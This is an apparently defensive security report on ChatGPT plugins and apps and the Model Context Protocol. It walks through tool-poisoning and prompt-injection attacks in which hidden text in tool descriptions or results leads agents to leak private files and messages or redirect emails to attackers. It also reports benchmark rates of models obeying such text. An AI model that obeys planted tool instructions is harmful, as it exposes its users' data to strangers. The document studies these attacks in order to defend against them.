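These attacks exploited ordinary errors in web login code and did not require anyone to mislead the model. A reviewer could not find such errors by reading a manifest, so an approved plugin with an honest author and an accurate description could still expose its users' accounts. In PluginLab's case, the error was in code that the plugin's author hadn't written.

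### From GPT Actions to apps

In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that any developer could publish. A feature called Actions connected them to outside services, much as plugins had. ChatGPT now warned users each time it sent data to a third party. If the developer marked an action as consequential, ChatGPT also asked for confirmation before every call to it. Carmel considered GPTs a major improvement, though Salt Labs had found a vulnerability in several of them too. Users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them from March 19, 2024, according to a news report reproduced by Vulners, a database of software flaws.

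The next version, apps, uses a toolkit that OpenAI describes as an extension of MCP. Each app's developer runs the MCP server that supplies the app's tool definitions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025) reports that submissions opened on December 17, 2025.

In 2026 OpenAI brought back the word "plugin" with a new meaning. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* defines a plugin as a package that can contain apps, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, and skills, which are written instructions for a task. Plugins are also replacing GPTs. On October 26, 2026, most affected Enterprise customers lost the ability to create new GPTs.

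### What OpenAI checks now

Developers must verify their identity, or that of their business, before they publish. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* also requires developers with an MCP server to prove that they control its domain. They must also supply a video and eight test cases, five in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline to act. If the plugin needs a login, the developer must give reviewers a test account with sample data.

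Many of the rules in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* address problems that Iqbal and colleagues found in 2023. Developers may not write descriptions that steer the model towards their own plugin or encourage its use beyond its purpose, as Expedia's did. Tools may not request the full conversation or collect passwords, which would rule out PDF Exporter and ChatSSHPlug as designed. OpenAI also rejects copycats and plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to someone else's service.

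Developers must list each operation as a separate tool, so that they can't hide an unreviewed one behind a general-purpose command. They must also annotate each tool to show whether it only reads data, whether it can do irreversible damage and whether it reaches the open internet. ChatGPT's safeguards use these annotations, so a false one could let a tool avoid some scrutiny. OpenAI lists annotations that don't match a tool's behaviour as a common reason for rejection.

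Some plugins also have an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which means OpenAI has reviewed them for quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI warns organisations that the badge does not replace their own security review.

These checks are good at catching authors who lie in a description or pretend to be another company. They also discourage dishonesty, because a verified author has a reputation to lose and OpenAI can remove the plugin. Registries that list MCP servers without review offer users less protection before installation. But reviewers see a plugin only at one moment, under test conditions, and much of its important behavior comes later.

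### Changes after approval

OpenAI has repeatedly changed how it handles updates. In 2023, a new API specification took effect immediately. Later, for apps, ChatGPT kept using the approved definitions until the developer submitted a new version. In the forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the user jbrodriguez had changed one tool description and couldn't work out why ChatGPT still showed the old one. The reply was that published definitions were a "reviewed snapshot".

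OpenAI now scans published servers every day. Under its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, ChatGPT drops deleted tools at once and makes new ones available only after they pass automated checks. If a developer changes a tool's definition, the old version stays in use until the new one passes. This is much safer than the 2023 arrangement and more convenient than the frozen snapshot, but an update can now reach users without a person reading it first.

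The scan covers tool definitions, but calls still go to the developer's live server. OpenAI keeps no copy of the server's code, and a developer can change what a tool returns without another review as long as the results still fit the tool's definition. If the library's server began recording every book a user asked about, its tool definitions and the answers users saw would not change.

Iqbal and colleagues suggested that platforms host the plugins' code themselves so they could review each update. That would cover more than the present scans do, but an app for a service such as Slack has to contact Slack's own systems, which the platform could not review.

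### Hostile text in an honest tool

Rehberger's attack would also have passed today's review, because neither plugin was malicious. The planted text was on a web page that no reviewer of Zapier or WebPilot had reason to read. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* rightly tells plugin developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers, so a plugin's approval is little evidence that the next request to it is genuine.

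OpenAI therefore relies on other controls while ChatGPT is running. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* records that since June 2026 users have been able to choose whether apps ask for permission always, before any change, or only before important changes. In some workspaces, administrators can also select "Never ask".

A setting that requires confirmation only before changes would be a weak defence against an attack like Rehberger's, which leaked a message by combining two actions that change nothing: reading an email and opening a web page. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026, is more relevant. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it limits outbound network requests to stop the last stage of such a theft. The model can still be misled, but it is harder for the data to get out.

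### Tools that skip the review

OpenAI reviews the tools in its public directory, but users can also connect servers it hasn't reviewed. InfoQ (2025) reported in October that developer mode now let ChatGPT make changes, such as updating a ticket or writing to a database, through any compatible MCP server. Until then, ChatGPT's built-in tools had mostly read information.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls the feature "powerful but dangerous" and warns of prompt injection, mistakes that destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information. The feature is for developers, but anyone with a Plus account can use it. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* also warns of misleading interfaces that could encourage users to take unsafe actions. An administrator must add a custom app before employees can use it, and each employee must then link their own account. In developer mode, the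 person or administrator who adds the server takes over the job of vetting it.

### The four questions

The plugin's author writes the tool definitions, and OpenAI decides whether the model may read them. In the public directory, OpenAI now decides this for updates as well as for the original submission. In developer mode, whoever connects the server decides, perhaps without having read the definitions.

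The model chooses which tool to call from the plugins that the user or an administrator has installed. A user can select a plugin by name, but ChatGPT also uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant. Developers therefore compete through their plugin descriptions to have their plugins chosen, which is why OpenAI has rules against steering the model. Developers who use function calling don't face this competition.

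Most calls that involve private data use the user's own account with the outside service. The plugin's developer may also hold credentials for that account, as AskTheCode did, and the user then depends on the security of a company they may know only from a store listing. Some workspaces instead use a connection set up by an administrator. If that connection gives an employee access to more data than they should have, the salary problem from the first section recurs.

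If something has misled the model, the user is supposed to notice when ChatGPT asks for permission, which it does only if the settings require it. The plugin's server can add its own check, as Zapier's did. OpenAI's reviewers can't help at that point because they see the tools, not the conversation. The user may not be watching either, since ChatGPT can now start a task when something happens in a connected app, such as a reply in a thread, possibly written by a stranger.

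## What the Model Context Protocol assigns to host, client and server

ChatGPT's apps run on MCP, but OpenAI added the review they go through. MCP is a public specification of the messages that clients and servers exchange, with rules for how each party should behave. Anyone can build a host or a server from it without permission. The current revision dates from July 28, 2026. The next is due on March 30, 2027, under a schedule that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in November.

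### The division of duties

In the Model Context Protocol, the host runs the conversation, controls the connections, handles the user's consent and assembles what the model reads. Each client connects to one server and keeps it separate from the others. A server can offer tools, data ("resources") and message templates for the user ("prompts").

A server is supposed to get only the information it needs. Suppose the library assistant is now an MCP host with two servers, one run by the library and one for the user's mail. When the model reserves a book, the library's server receives the title and branch but not the rest of the conversation, and it has no connection to the mail server.

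The designers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build", so they gave the harder work to the host. This makes sense, because there are many more servers than hosts, and a large software company is better able to design a consent screen than someone who publishes a small server in their spare time. But as a result, one careless host weakens the protection around every server connected to it.

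### Which duties are binding

The Model Context Protocol specification marks its binding rules with capitalized words. MUST is an absolute requirement, while SHOULD allows an exception if the developer has a good reason and has weighed the consequences. According to the specification's front page, these words have those meanings only when capitalized. The page's statements about consent are in lowercase, so these definitions don't apply to them.

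The table combines the front page with Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls.

| Duty | Who has it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool | Host | "must", in small letters |
| Obtain consent before exposing the user's data to a server | Host | "must", in small letters |
| Make sure a person can refuse a tool call | Host | SHOULD |
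| Ask for confirmation of sensitive operations | Client | SHOULD |
| Show the user a call's inputs before sending it | Client | SHOULD |
| Check results before the model reads them | Client | SHOULD |
| Keep a log of tool use | Client | SHOULD |
| Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Client | MUST |
| Check inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs | Server | MUST |

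In practice, most of the client's duties fall to the host, since the client has no screen of its own.

The front page requires consent before every tool call, while the binding text only recommends that a person be able to refuse calls and that the client ask about sensitive ones. A host that looks up library hours without asking goes against the front page but can still conform to the specification.

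The looser rule is practical, because an agent that stopped before every search could hardly work unattended. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, nevertheless suggested that developers treat the SHOULDs as MUSTs. That is good advice for a tool that sends mail, but applying it to every tool could produce so many prompts that users stop reading them.

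The strictest rules on tool calls apply to servers, which are often the parties the user knows least about. A hostile server will ignore these rules. An honest server can check its inputs and control access, but it is unclear how it could sanitise a web page for a model. Although it can strip out code, no known filter reliably finds instructions hidden in ordinary prose.

The specification's MUSTs on inputs and access control are normative security requirements, but none of its MUSTs on tool calls requires anyone to stop a misled model. Mohiuddin overstates this gap in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, by writing that the specification has no normative security requirements.

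### Why the protocol can't enforce its principles

According to the front page, "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The protocol governs messages between client and server, but the host obtains consent from the user. The mail server receives the same request to send a message whether the user approved the draft or the host never asked. An extra field marked "approved" wouldn't help, because the host would fill it in. The client also can't observe what a remote server does with reservation details after receiving them.

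The US National Security Agency (NSA) published its guidance on the protocol, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, in May 2026, before the current revision took effect. The guidance describes the protocol's security as "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The NSA found that many implementations omit authentication or keep almost no logs. Even when users approve a server at the start, it can often gain new capabilities later without further approval.

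The NSA recommends adding cryptographic signatures to messages. A signature would show which program sent a request and that nobody had altered it on the way, but not that the user wanted it, because the host would sign a misled model's calls too.

Function-calling APIs have the same limitation, but there the developer who skips a check also wrote the tool. An MCP server's developer has to rely on hosts that other people wrote, including some written after the server's release.

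### Where the isolation stops

MCP keeps the connections separate, but the definitions and results from all the servers go into one model context. The model needs this shared context to use two servers together, for example to mail Maria the hours that the library's server returned.

As a result, text from one server can affect what happens at another. When the model chooses how to use the mail tool, its context also includes the definitions from the library's server. When it writes a search query, its context may contain a private letter from the mailbox, and the query goes to whoever runs the search server. If the query includes part of the letter, that part leaks even though no server has accessed another and every client has communicated only with its own server.

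The architecture page makes the host responsible for controlling interactions between servers, but describes no method for doing so. If a proposed search included text from the user's mailbox, for example, the host would have to detect where that text came from and decide whether the search company should have it.

The front page also advises treating descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A host can do this with annotations, because its own code reads them. But the model needs the main description to use the tool, so if the host doesn't trust that text, its only safe choice is to leave the tool out.

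Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, so the specification recommends that the client add a prefix to distinguish them. The prefix should not be the name a server gives itself, because two servers can give themselves the same name. The NSA reports that attackers have used name collisions to make agents load the attackers' code.

### Tool annotations

A host that doesn't ask about every call needs some way to decide which ones to ask about. For this purpose, a server can add annotations to its tool definitions. The library's reservation tool might have these:

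```json
{
  "name": "reserve_book",
  "description": "Reserves a book at a city library branch.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": { "type": "string" },
      "branch": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["title", "branch"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
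  }
}
```

Annotations have been part of MCP since March 2025. Apart from a display title, there are four, and each is either true or false.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
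| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

If a server supplies no annotations for a tool, the client should by default assume that the tool makes changes, that the changes may be destructive, that repeating a call is unsafe and that the tool reaches the outside world. But in March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that many servers omit annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

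All four annotations are hints, and a server can set them to any value. Under Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

The rule depends on which servers count as trusted, and the specification leaves that to each client. The maintainers wrote that most clients treat any server the user has installed as trusted. The rule therefore has little effect in those clients.

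### Whether an untrusted hint is any use

During review of the original proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a hint "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers.

Hosmer seems to be right about untrusted servers. A hostile server benefits from making a dangerous tool look safe, so a client can't rely on a hint that a tool is safe. The client could safely act on a warning, but the defaults already treat tools as dangerous. An untrusted server's annotations therefore give a client that applies the defaults no reason to act differently.

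The maintainers reply that trust can come from elsewhere. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to believe their annotations, and can use them to skip the confirmation prompt for read-only tools and require one before a deletion. OpenAI's review gives ChatGPT similar grounds for relying on annotations in the public directory. Policy software can also weigh annotations alongside other evidence. In each case, the annotation expresses in a standard form something the client has separate grounds to believe.

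In March, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The nearest equivalent in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on. The maintainers also reported that developers of autonomous agents saw confirmations as friction and preferred to limit damage with a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access), while businesses wanted more annotations than MCP offered.

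### What annotations can't do

An annotation doesn't make the model more resistant to planted text, and it can't stop a server from claiming that a tool only reads data and then deleting the user's files. For a firm guarantee, the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing.

They also point out that an annotation describes one tool, while the danger often comes from combining tools. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Anyone who controls some of that content can try to make the agent send out the private data. Researchers have demonstrated this with a hostile calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code.

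The same danger exists without MCP, as Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT plugins showed. But MCP makes the combination easy to create, because users routinely connect several servers to one conversation. Using the library's server and the mail server together could be unsafe even if each is safe alone, and neither server's author would know about the danger.

The existing hints describe these combinations poorly because none marks a tool as having access to private data. A host that skipped approval prompts for read-only tools would not stop an attack like Rehberger's. If it also checked `openWorldHint`, it could ask the user before opening the web page.

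GitHub and OpenAI staff have proposed trust and sensitivity annotations that would help a host recognise when a conversation has all three parts of the trifecta. Their proposal was one of five open in March. In July, the Model Context Protocol group responsible for annotations still listed new proposals as drafts and had not decided whether tool results should carry annotations. Annotating results would be useful for web search, because the same tool can return pages from anyone.

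### What changed in July 2026

Until the July revision, a client first opened a session with the server, and the two exchanged protocol versions and capabilities. A remote server could issue a session ID for the client to include in every later request. The server could keep its own record of the session and send requests to the client over an open connection.

Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the opening exchange and sessions. Each request now includes everything needed to interpret it, so any copy of a server can answer it. The main aim was to make large services easier to run, but the change also moved some work between the parties.

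For example, a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The model now handles information that used to pass only between client and server, and the server has to check that whoever presents an identifier is allowed to use it.

Servers also have a new way to ask questions. If the library's main branch has no copy of a book, its server can reply to the reservation call like this:

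```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "other_branch": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Central has no copy. Reserve one at Riverside?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "reserve": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["reserve"]
        }
      }
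    }
  },
  "requestState": "value that the client returns unchanged"
}
```

When a server has a question for the user, the host presents it, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Under the revision previewed in Model Context Protocol (2026), a server may ask the client for something only while handling one of the client's requests. Earlier versions only recommended this. The new rule partly addresses a complaint in the NSA's guidance that MCP lets servers query clients, whereas clients normally query servers.

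An honest server can also use these questions to check with the user. The head of product at Supabase, a database company, said its tools could now ask for confirmation before a query that deletes data. Zapier verified the user's confirmation itself, but an MCP server has to trust the host to ask a person and not let the model answer. A hostile server can ask a misleading question in the same way, but only after the client has sent it a request.

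### Sampling and roots

The revision deprecated two features that had given servers and hosts other ways to interact. They remain available for at least twelve months, but new software shouldn't adopt them.

Sampling allowed a server to have the host run a prompt through the user's model, so the server didn't need its own model. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) required users to approve these requests and said they should control the prompt. Few clients supported sampling, partly because the approval steps were hard to build. The proposal to deprecate it also notes that it exposed users to prompt injection and data theft. One sampling option let a server request context from all connected servers, which worked against the isolation between them. The project had already discouraged that option in 2025, according to its changelog.

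A server that needs a model is now supposed to use a provider's API directly. This gives the server less access to the user's conversation, but also means the user can no longer review the prompts it runs.

Roots allowed a host to tell a server which folders to work in, but servers never had to comply. The replacements include naming the folder in the server's configuration and passing it as a tool argument. Configuration is safer, because the model usually writes the arguments and a misled model could name a different folder. With either method, only the operating system or a sandbox can confine a hostile server.

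Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* explains that the standalone sampling and roots requests are gone, but that a server can still include the same requests in an "input required" reply. A host that supports sampling therefore still needs an approval step, even though the front page no longer lists the principle that called for one.

### New places to check, and new risks

The revision also makes it easier to check calls outside the host. Requests to remote servers now carry the tool's name in a header, so a company's network gateway can block a tool, such as one that deletes records, without reading the content of each request. But the name alone wouldn't show who an email was going to.

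The security company Akamai credits the revision with ending protocol-level session hijacking and unsolicited questions from servers. It also warns of new risks, including phishing through MCP Apps, an optional extension that lets a server display interactive screens inside a chat. The host runs these screens in an isolated frame and applies its usual consent checks to any action they request. Akamai sells protection against such attacks, but the concern is reasonable because a screen in an isolated frame can still display a password prompt.

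### What the official security guidance covers

The project publishes a page of security best practices for developers. The Model Context Protocol page has eleven topics.

| Subject | Topics | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization and tokens | Confused Deputy Problem; Token Passthrough; Mix-Up Attacks; Localhost Redirect URI Impersonation; CIMD Trust Policies; Scope Minimization | 6 |
| Unsafe web addresses | Server-Side Request Forgery; OAuth Authorization URL Validation | 2 |
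| Programs on the user's machine | Local MCP Server Compromise; stdio Transport Security in Proxy Scenarios | 2 |
| Identifiers for saved data | State Handle Hijacking | 1 |
| A misled model | None | 0 |

In the topic called "Confused Deputy Problem", the deputy is an MCP server that connects users to another company's service. An attacker takes advantage of a user's earlier consent to obtain access, which does not require misleading the model.

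The page's stated purpose partly explains the gap. It supplements the authorization rules, and its main readers include the developers who implement them. Some of its advice does limit the damage a misled model can do. For example, it recommends that clients start with low-risk permissions and request more only when a task needs them. This advice is meant to address stolen tokens, but it also prevents planted text from making an agent delete records if the agent has no permission to delete anything.

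Still, this page gives host developers detailed instructions for opening a login address safely, but no guidance on which tool calls to show the user. That guidance is on the tools page, among the recommendations marked SHOULD. The maintainers discuss prompt injection most fully in their post on annotations, which is not binding.

The guidance may become broader. The Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group, which writes and reviews it, is also responsible for developing a shared account of how attackers could target MCP. The group's work includes how to verify that a server is what it claims to be, and what should happen when a server's tools or behaviour change after approval. OpenAI already handles both for its own directory. In a protocol with no central operator, hosts, registries and server authors would need to agree on a method.

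### The four questions

The server's author writes the tool definitions. The specification sets their format but doesn't require anyone to review them. A server may change its list of tools, and it should notify clients that have asked for updates, but a dishonest server could withhold the notice.

The model chooses which tool to call from all those the host has loaded. The specification also allows other designs, such as a host that has the user pick a tool from a menu. Server authors therefore can't be sure whether the model or a person chose a given call.

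A local server typically runs with the same rights on the user's machine as the host. A remote server may use an access token from the user, its own credentials, or both. MCP makes authorization optional, so some servers accept calls from anyone who can reach them.

If something has misled the model, the specification relies mainly on the user to notice. It recommends that the host show the user the tool's inputs and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, but a host can let the user turn these prompts off. The mail server could then be the last program able to check a message to a stranger's address, and it would receive only a valid request from the user's own client.

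## Servers that mislead the model through their tool descriptions

An MCP host has to give the model a description of every tool, and a stranger may have written it. On April 1, 2025, about four months after MCP's release, the security company Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification*, which showed how much influence a description's author can have over the model. It introduced the term "tool poisoning" for instructions planted in a tool definition.

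Invariant Labs tested the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, by connecting it to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. Text in the tool's description led the model to read private files on the user's machine, including login keys, and send their contents to the server along with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed little more than the tool's name and hid the stolen text, so the user would have thought they were only approving an addition.

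The design assumed that tool descriptions would only describe tools. The model read the full description, but the user, who was supposed to catch any problem the model caused, saw at most a shortened version.

### How one server can interfere with another

Invariant Labs then connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a hostile one that again offered a tool for adding numbers. When the user asked for an email to a particular person, the model addressed it to the attacker and didn't mention the change. The model didn't have to call the hostile tool for this to happen. In the library example, a sentence in the description of the book-reservation tool could lead the model to send Maria's email to a stranger.

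A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) described a more elaborate demonstration. The agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a hostile one that offered a fact of the day. The hostile server first gave a harmless tool description, then replaced it with a malicious one the second time it started. After that, when the user sent a WhatsApp message, the model sent it to the attacker's number, along with chat history it had read earlier.

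Several protections were in place or could have been added, but none of them addressed the attack.

| Protection | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|
| Separate connections for the two servers | The model read both servers' descriptions |
| A sandbox around the hostile server | The attack didn't depend on the server's code |
| WhatsApp's encryption | The agent read and sent messages as the user |
| Approval of the tool at installation | The description changed afterwards |
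| Approval of each message | The dialog showed an unfamiliar number and only the start of the text |

The isolation between connections worked as designed, since the two servers never communicated and the hostile one never received a call. But that isolation didn't extend to the model's context. The stolen messages left through WhatsApp, so blocking the hostile server's network access wouldn't have stopped the theft. The agent was the confused deputy, using access to WhatsApp that the hostile server didn't have.

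### Descriptions that change after approval

Invariant Labs used the term "rug pull" for a server changing a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Some hosts showed the user the description at first but gave no notice when it changed. Honest developers also revise their descriptions, to correct an error or explain a new feature, so a host can't simply forbid changes. But a host is mistaken if it treats a user's approval of a tool as approval of whatever the server later offers under the same name.

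*CVE-2025-54136*, a report by Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) for the security company Check Point, describes a similar flaw in how Cursor started servers. A shared software project can include a configuration file that lists each MCP server's name and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry, but tied the approval only to the name. Someone with permission to edit the project could later replace the command, and Cursor would run the new one without asking again whenever the user opened the project.

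Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor fixed it on July 29 in version 1.3, which required a new approval for any change to an entry, even an added space. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity at 7.2 out of 10. The score is not higher because the attacker first needed write access to the project or to the user's machine. An assessment added to the record in August 2025 listed no exploitation.

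This flaw is a clear example of approval attached to a name instead of to the content. It was not tool poisoning, because the attacker changed a command and didn't need to mislead the model.

The fix also misses some changes to tool definitions because it compares configuration entries. The entry for a remote server may contain little more than an address, which stays the same when the server sends a new description. A local server can also update itself without changing the command that starts it. To detect these changes, a host has to compare the tool definitions each time it receives them.

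### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran an early large test using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They used language models to help write poisoned descriptions for each server and checked the descriptions by hand. In each of about 1,300 cases, they added one poisoned description to the server's genuine ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the calls it proposed. An attack succeeded if the model proposed a harmful call to a genuine tool.

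Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The lowest rate was 5.1%, for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks worked most often (46.7%) when they altered a detail of a call the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. These attacks are probably the hardest for users to notice, because users are expecting the call.

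The models in MCPTox almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the planted text. In 18.9% of the failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool, which didn't count as a success because the test required a call to a genuine tool. A low attack success rate is therefore not good evidence that a model recognised the attack.

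Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to mislead. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised the attack's success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. They suggest the attack exploits a model's ability to follow instructions.

They then tried using attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of hostile tool results, as tool descriptions. These succeeded against Qwen3-8B at most 0.1% of the time. Invariant Labs had difficulty moving an attack from a tool description to a tool result. It had to rewrite its WhatsApp attack to make it work from an incoming message, and even then the message route was slightly harder. Invariant Labs suggested that models may give tool results less authority than descriptions, as OpenAI intends with its ranking of instructions.

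These findings can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of wording, but they suggest that a model's score against hostile web pages and emails is weak evidence of how it will treat a hostile tool description.

### Newer models

Most of the models in MCPTox are now old. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026, including several recent ones. They combined each model with each of 11 agent frameworks and with OpenAI's plain API, and ran 45 attack scenarios on each combination, most of them using poisoned descriptions. The tools actually ran, and the researchers planted a fake secret to see whether it reached a server they controlled.

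Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a result, but the rate varied greatly by model.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The link between ability and vulnerability in MCPTox is not a general rule, because Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones. But Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor, so newer models are not always safer.

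The secret reached the researchers' server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, but that figure understates the danger. In about half of the successes, the model called one of the hostile server's own tools, which recorded the call but didn't send anything on. A real attacker could have kept whatever the call contained.

Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them its output described the text as a prompt injection and the model then made the harmful call anyway. A host therefore can't assume that a model which describes an attack has also stopped it.

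The lowest rates may make those models look somewhat safer than they are. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models may have been exposed to similar attacks in training, because the scenarios came from published techniques. They also didn't tailor their attacks to each model, which a determined attacker would do.

### How much the host matters

None of the frameworks Shaikh and Montaruli tested checked tool descriptions for planted instructions. In nine of the 12 setups, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. The rates for the other three were side effects of other design choices. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios. AG2's was 4.6%, mainly because it rarely completed the outgoing calls the attacks needed. The highest rate, 34.4%, was for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program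 code.

For *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), Huang, Huang and colleagues tried four poisoned tools on each of seven finished applications in November 2025. The tools were meant to make the application read private files, record the use of other tools, create a misleading link, or run a script from the internet.

| Application | Model | Prevented | Partly succeeded | Succeeded |
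|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cursor | Several, under the default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Huang and colleagues report success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop (none of four attacks) to 100% for Cursor (all four). The researchers classified the outcomes themselves, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they credited Gemini CLI and Claude Code with preventing the misleading link because both run in a text terminal, where such a link can't appear. Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", so it is unclear whether the poisoned description alone would have been enough.

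Their test can't support their conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the applications didn't all use the same model. Cursor, which did worst, used several. They also attribute some of the successful defences to Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than to the application around it. In Shaikh and Montaruli's larger test, which ran the same models through almost every framework, the model mattered far more than the framework.

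However, the screen design of a finished application affects whether the user can notice an attack. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument in their approval dialogs, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long ones. The WhatsApp demonstration had exploited the same weakness in Cursor. Five of the seven applications accepted tool descriptions without checking their content, and the other two checked it only partially.

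### Servers that become hostile after a period of good behaviour

A server can also keep its tool definitions unchanged but start returning false results. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models and 360 tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and software repositories. In each task, the server returned correct results for the first few calls and then began returning altered ones. It might report on the wrong company, change a result from pass to fail, or omit a warning about private data.

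The attacks succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions in which the agent received an altered answer. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 60.2%, and GPT-4.1 the highest, at 74.1%. For most tasks, an attack counted as successful if the agent's final answer repeated the false information.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 70.9% of these sessions but in only 1.5% of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs. The difference makes sense because a false share price contains no suspicious instruction. If the server is the agent's only source, even a careful model may be unable to tell that the price is wrong. Attempts to make the agent seek secrets outside its task succeeded only 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the model.

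Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that a server's initial period of correct answers makes the agent less likely to question later ones. That is plausible, but they report no comparison with a server that gave false answers from the start. Without one, the high success rate could mean that agents accept tool output whether or not the server has been accurate before. The initial period does help an attacker in another way, because anyone who tests the server before using it will see only correct answers.

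The paper also tests a defence called SHIELD, which sits between the agent and the server. During the honest period, SHIELD learns what normal answers look like, and it then blocks later ones that differ too much. It checks for missing or empty fields, unusual numbers and, using another language model, implausible content. The main results rely on the first two kinds of check.

SHIELD reduced the attacks' average success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%. It helped most with web browsing, where the rate fell from 70.6% to 26.8%, and least with software repositories, where it fell from 70.0% to 64.7%. When the server returned genuine data about the wrong company or project, the attack still succeeded 74.0% of the time, because the answer looked normal in every way SHIELD could measure.

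SHIELD also wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest answers. If these errors were independent, more than half of sessions with ten honest answers would have at least one false alarm. That rate might be acceptable for financial research, where someone can check a second source, but it would be annoying in an assistant that looks up library hours.

### What each defence repairs

The four defences most often proposed against poisoned descriptions each correct a different assumption.

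| Defence | Assumption it repairs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the full description | The user knows what the model has read | Text the user doesn't read or understand |
| Pinning the definition and asking again after a change | The tool is still the one the user approved | Tools that were hostile from the start, and false results |
| Scanning the description | A description contains only a description | Unfamiliar wording, and instructions placed elsewhere |
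| Signing the definition | It comes unaltered from the publisher it names | A dishonest or compromised publisher |

Invariant Labs recommended that hosts show users everything the model will read in a tool description. This would help a careful administrator who approves servers for a whole company more than it would help most individuals. If a user connects five servers with ten tools each, and every description has the three sentences Anthropic advises as a minimum, the user has 150 sentences to read before starting work. Showing the full contents of a call before it runs is more useful, because the user knows who should receive a message even if they have never read a tool description.

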